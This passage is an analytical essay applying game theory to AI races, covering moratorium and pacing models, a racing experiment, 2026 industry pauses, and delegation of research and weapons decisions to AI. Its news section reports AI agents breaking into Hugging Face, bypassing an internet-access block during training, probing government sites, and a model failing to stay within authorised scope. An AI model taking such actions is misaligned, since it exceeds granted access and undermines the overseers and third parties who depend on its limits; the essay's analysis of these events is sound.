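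The problem of trust becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose b is ten times g, and each of the other developers independently holds back with the same probability. A developer with one rival should hold back if that probability is above 10 per cent. With four rivals, the probability must be above 56 per cent, and with nineteen, above 89 per cent.

### When a moratorium or a slower pace would pay

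In the May 2026 preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues calculate when a moratorium on ASI would serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and may still build ASI first. A racer moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of losing control, in which case both states lose C. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 when the winner takes everything.

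For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what building ASI requires, a racer beats a pausing rival 82 per cent of the time. The model then gives each state these payoffs:

| Cost of losing control, C | Rival pauses: I pause | Rival pauses: I race | Rival races: I pause | Rival races: I race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Trust dilemma |
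| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better |

The game changes when C is about 1.6 and again when it is about 8.9. Both boundaries fall if losing safely still brings some benefit. They also fall if states are less sure what ASI requires, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the race.

The result changes if one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. If C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the other does, and the laggard races to exploit the pause. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. If C is above about 3.6, the laggard prefers to pause as well. Neither state then needs to trust the other, because the leader would pause in any case.

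Roussel and colleagues argue that such conditions may be closer than people assume, because concern about losing control has risen. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows that people worry more, but C measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning. More capable AI systems can raise both, so C might not rise. The 15 per cent figure is also an assumption. They base it on surveys of researchers and acknowledge that the answers are very uncertain.

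Companies can change course from month to month, which a single choice between racing and pausing doesn't capture. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit and can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the fastest possible development. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and this risk can grow as the gap widens.

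The outcome depends on the level of risk:

- At low risk, both firms race, and they can't sustain a permanent slowdown.
- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so expectations decide which one occurs.
- At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and an unrestricted race is not.

Suppose that profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms race, and that safety research advances at half the top speed of development. Firms that slow down to match safety research give up 5 percentage points of growth a year, but they are jointly better off if racing would expose them to an effective disaster risk of more than 5 per cent a year. The condition for each firm to stick to the slower pace is stricter, because a firm might prefer to pull ahead alone.

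In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind always races to catch up, while the leader goes only a certain distance beyond safety research and then waits. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research is almost as fast as development. Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

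*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also concludes that cumulative catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation between states. None of these models can establish which game the real actors are in, because that depends on how their leaders weigh catastrophe against victory, which nobody has measured.

### People in a race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology, and in every round both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development.

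Safe development moved a player forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

A single round is a deadlock, because both players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who got further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

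Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum p. The researchers set p at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different groups. Two players who always chose safe could expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe could expect (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − p) = 68(1 − p) each. Two safe players could therefore expect more than two unsafe players if p exceeded about 13 per cent.

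The same calculation for a player who is unsafe while the other is safe gives 121.6(1 − p), and the safe player in that pair gets 5.4. If players could choose only between always safe and always unsafe, the race would be a different game at different levels of risk:

| Maximum risk p | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Both unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
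| 30% (not tested) | 59 | 85.1 | 5.4 | 47.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Trust dilemma |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Trust dilemma |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma at 51.5 per cent. Above 92.1 per cent, safety is the better choice whatever the other player does.

At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player choosing between these two policies should be safe only if she thinks the other player is at least 68 per cent likely to be safe. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that threshold falls to 3 per cent. The higher risk should therefore have made people much more cautious, and the researchers had predicted a smaller increase in caution. But after the first round, participants in both groups chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Their appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

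Participants in the 10 per cent group chose unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. The researchers added this group after seeing the first results. More of its members were also from South Africa (69 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group), so risk may not explain the whole difference.

Players could also mix safe and unsafe rounds, which weakens the case for calling the race a trust dilemma. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a single unsafe round puts a player half a step ahead and wins her the whole prize, while her risk of a setback is only one-ninth of the maximum. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, this raises her expected total from 59 to about 103. Accordingly, when Fernández Domingos and Han allowed players to copy each other's last move, they found that unconditional safety was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At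 10 and 60 per cent, the only equilibria led to unsafe play throughout, while at 90 per cent the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy the other player.

A real agreement could have the same weakness. Katzke and Futerman expect imperfect inspection to be good enough because a state has little to gain from racing alone. But if a small violation could decide the race while adding little risk, a state would have a great deal to gain from it, and inspectors would need to catch small violations as well as large ones.

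The other player's last move was the strongest predictor of what participants did. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the other player had chosen unsafe. The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. That effect was statistically significant in only one of the four models that included race position, and barely so (p = 0.048). In that model, after a round in which both players had chosen safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, and they caution that the results do not show what caused each choice.

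The argument for a trust dilemma is that a disaster would hit everyone. The experiment could not test this argument because the winner's setback did not harm the loser. Its results do suggest that people pay more attention to what a rival has just done than to the size of the risk. If executives behave the same way, companies could copy a rival's visible shortcut faster than the payoffs alone would predict.

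### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic, which develops Claude, used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this promise in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, since holding back alone is the worst outcome in each. The new condition resembles the behaviour of the leader in the two recent models, which can wait because it is ahead.

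OpenAI, by contrast, stopped work several times without waiting for anyone. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September an agent in a training run got round a block on internet access. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

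OpenAI's rivals did not stop when it paused in September. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week. A company in either game would be reluctant to hold back alone, so the most likely explanation is that continuing had become a bad choice for OpenAI itself. Its agents had attacked another company, and a further incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. In the simple model, g had temporarily become negative. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition concerns OpenAI's own systems and would be the same if it had no competitors.

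Between the two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

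Players in a trust dilemma would make matching pledges like these, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same pledge and go on racing, because the pledges were to admit evaluators and neither company promised to develop AI more slowly. Support for a slower pace can also have a commercial motive. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A pledge to slow down if named rivals did the same, with a way for outsiders to check, would be much stronger evidence of a trust dilemma, especially if the companies kept it after a rival had the chance to pull ahead.

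Governments have done little since then to provide such checks. Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. The United States and China also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help one government explain an accident to the other, but neither would learn from it whether the other was holding back on AI development.

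### Who decides in the laboratory and on the battlefield

None of these pauses settles who makes the decisions. A company can develop AI slowly while AI systems run its research, or race with a human approving every step. Anthropic called for a slower pace in the same month that it reported a rise in research led by its own models. According to Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), Claude led 26 per cent of the work on Anthropic's next models in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

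Claude did this work under human supervision, so that figure does not mean that Anthropic has delegated a quarter of its research decisions. Readers cannot tell from the figure whether the supervision was real or nominal. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings.

Other evidence suggests that people still add value to research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which completes well-defined tasks while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. For now, the private gain from delegating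 therefore seems large for engineering and small or negative for scientific judgement.

Once AI systems judge research well enough for delegation to save time, laboratories will have to weigh a lead against mutual restraint, as in a race. A laboratory that lets AI systems design their successors unsupervised may gain speed, but a dangerous successor could harm everyone, so one such laboratory might be enough to cause a disaster. If the laboratory prefers mutual restraint to the lead, the game is a trust dilemma. But rivals would find it hard to tell whether it was keeping an agreement.

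Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not closely integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A project to build ASI might meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Human authority over research meets neither, because a laboratory where scientists make the decisions uses the same offices and computers as one where they only sign off on an AI's decisions. Evaluators working inside the company could see the difference if someone asked them to look for it.

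Autonomous weapons are even harder to inspect, since some existing weapons would need only a new instruction to fire without human approval. Delegating to them brings some gain whether or not the enemy keeps humans in control. For example, a drone that chooses its own targets can carry on when jamming cuts the link to its operator. The rest of the gain arises because the enemy has delegated, as when operators who take ten seconds to approve a shot face weapons that fire in one. If the gain that doesn't depend on the enemy outweighs the risk of an accidental war, armies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. If most of the gain comes from matching an enemy that has delegated, they are in a trust dilemma.

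A description of a conflict rarely reveals whether the dilemma or the problem of trust is the larger part. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 1,612 catalogued AI risks into six standard games. It classified 604 as involving strategic interaction and matched each to about three games on average. In one of the resulting scenarios, a defence minister faces a prisoner's dilemma over autonomous weapons, but only because the instructions specified that game's payoffs.

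Cobben and colleagues then asked AI models what they would do. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limiting the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating. Across the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action that was better for both sides 98 per cent of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2 per cent of the time. A minister who relied on such advice might keep or abandon human control depending on which company had supplied the model.

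### Leaders who do not want to lose control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, disputes the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that competition could strip people of their influence. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the states that matter most. If AI systems reliably do what their operators want, those people have strong selfish reasons to stop competing before they lose control themselves. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation. The notes conclude that a small elite is far more likely to end up with power than everyone is to lose it. They also argue that handing decisions to AI systems could be good if the systems are competent and well-intentioned, in which case the game would be a deadlock.

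The objection is strongest when there are very few leaders. Suppose that control is lost gradually, that each leader who delegates causes an equal share of the loss, and that b is again ten times g. With two leaders, each would give up 5g of shared benefit to gain g by delegating, so neither delegates, whatever the other does. With twenty, each would give up only half of g, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. According to the notes, a general loss of control is most plausible in a scenario with about twenty frontier companies and several rival blocs.

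Selfish leaders also have a reason to protect only their own authority. A chief executive who keeps final authority over her company loses no power when AI systems replace its loan officers or research managers. Human authority could therefore disappear everywhere in an organisation except at the top.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting. They did not agree to any inspections, and a promise that nobody can check would be worth little in a prisoner's dilemma. But the United States had already adopted the same policy in its *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), which suggests that it prefers human control whatever China does. A mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it, and few presidents would want to hand the decision to launch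 to a machine.

The preference for human control might not survive a change in the technology. A state that feared losing its leaders and most of its missiles in a surprise attack would have a reason to automate its retaliation, and Katzke and Futerman expect ASI to create that fear. Human control could also become nominal without any change of policy. If AI systems interpret the radar data and draw up the options, a president with a few minutes to respond will still give any launch order, but may have no way to check the warning behind it.
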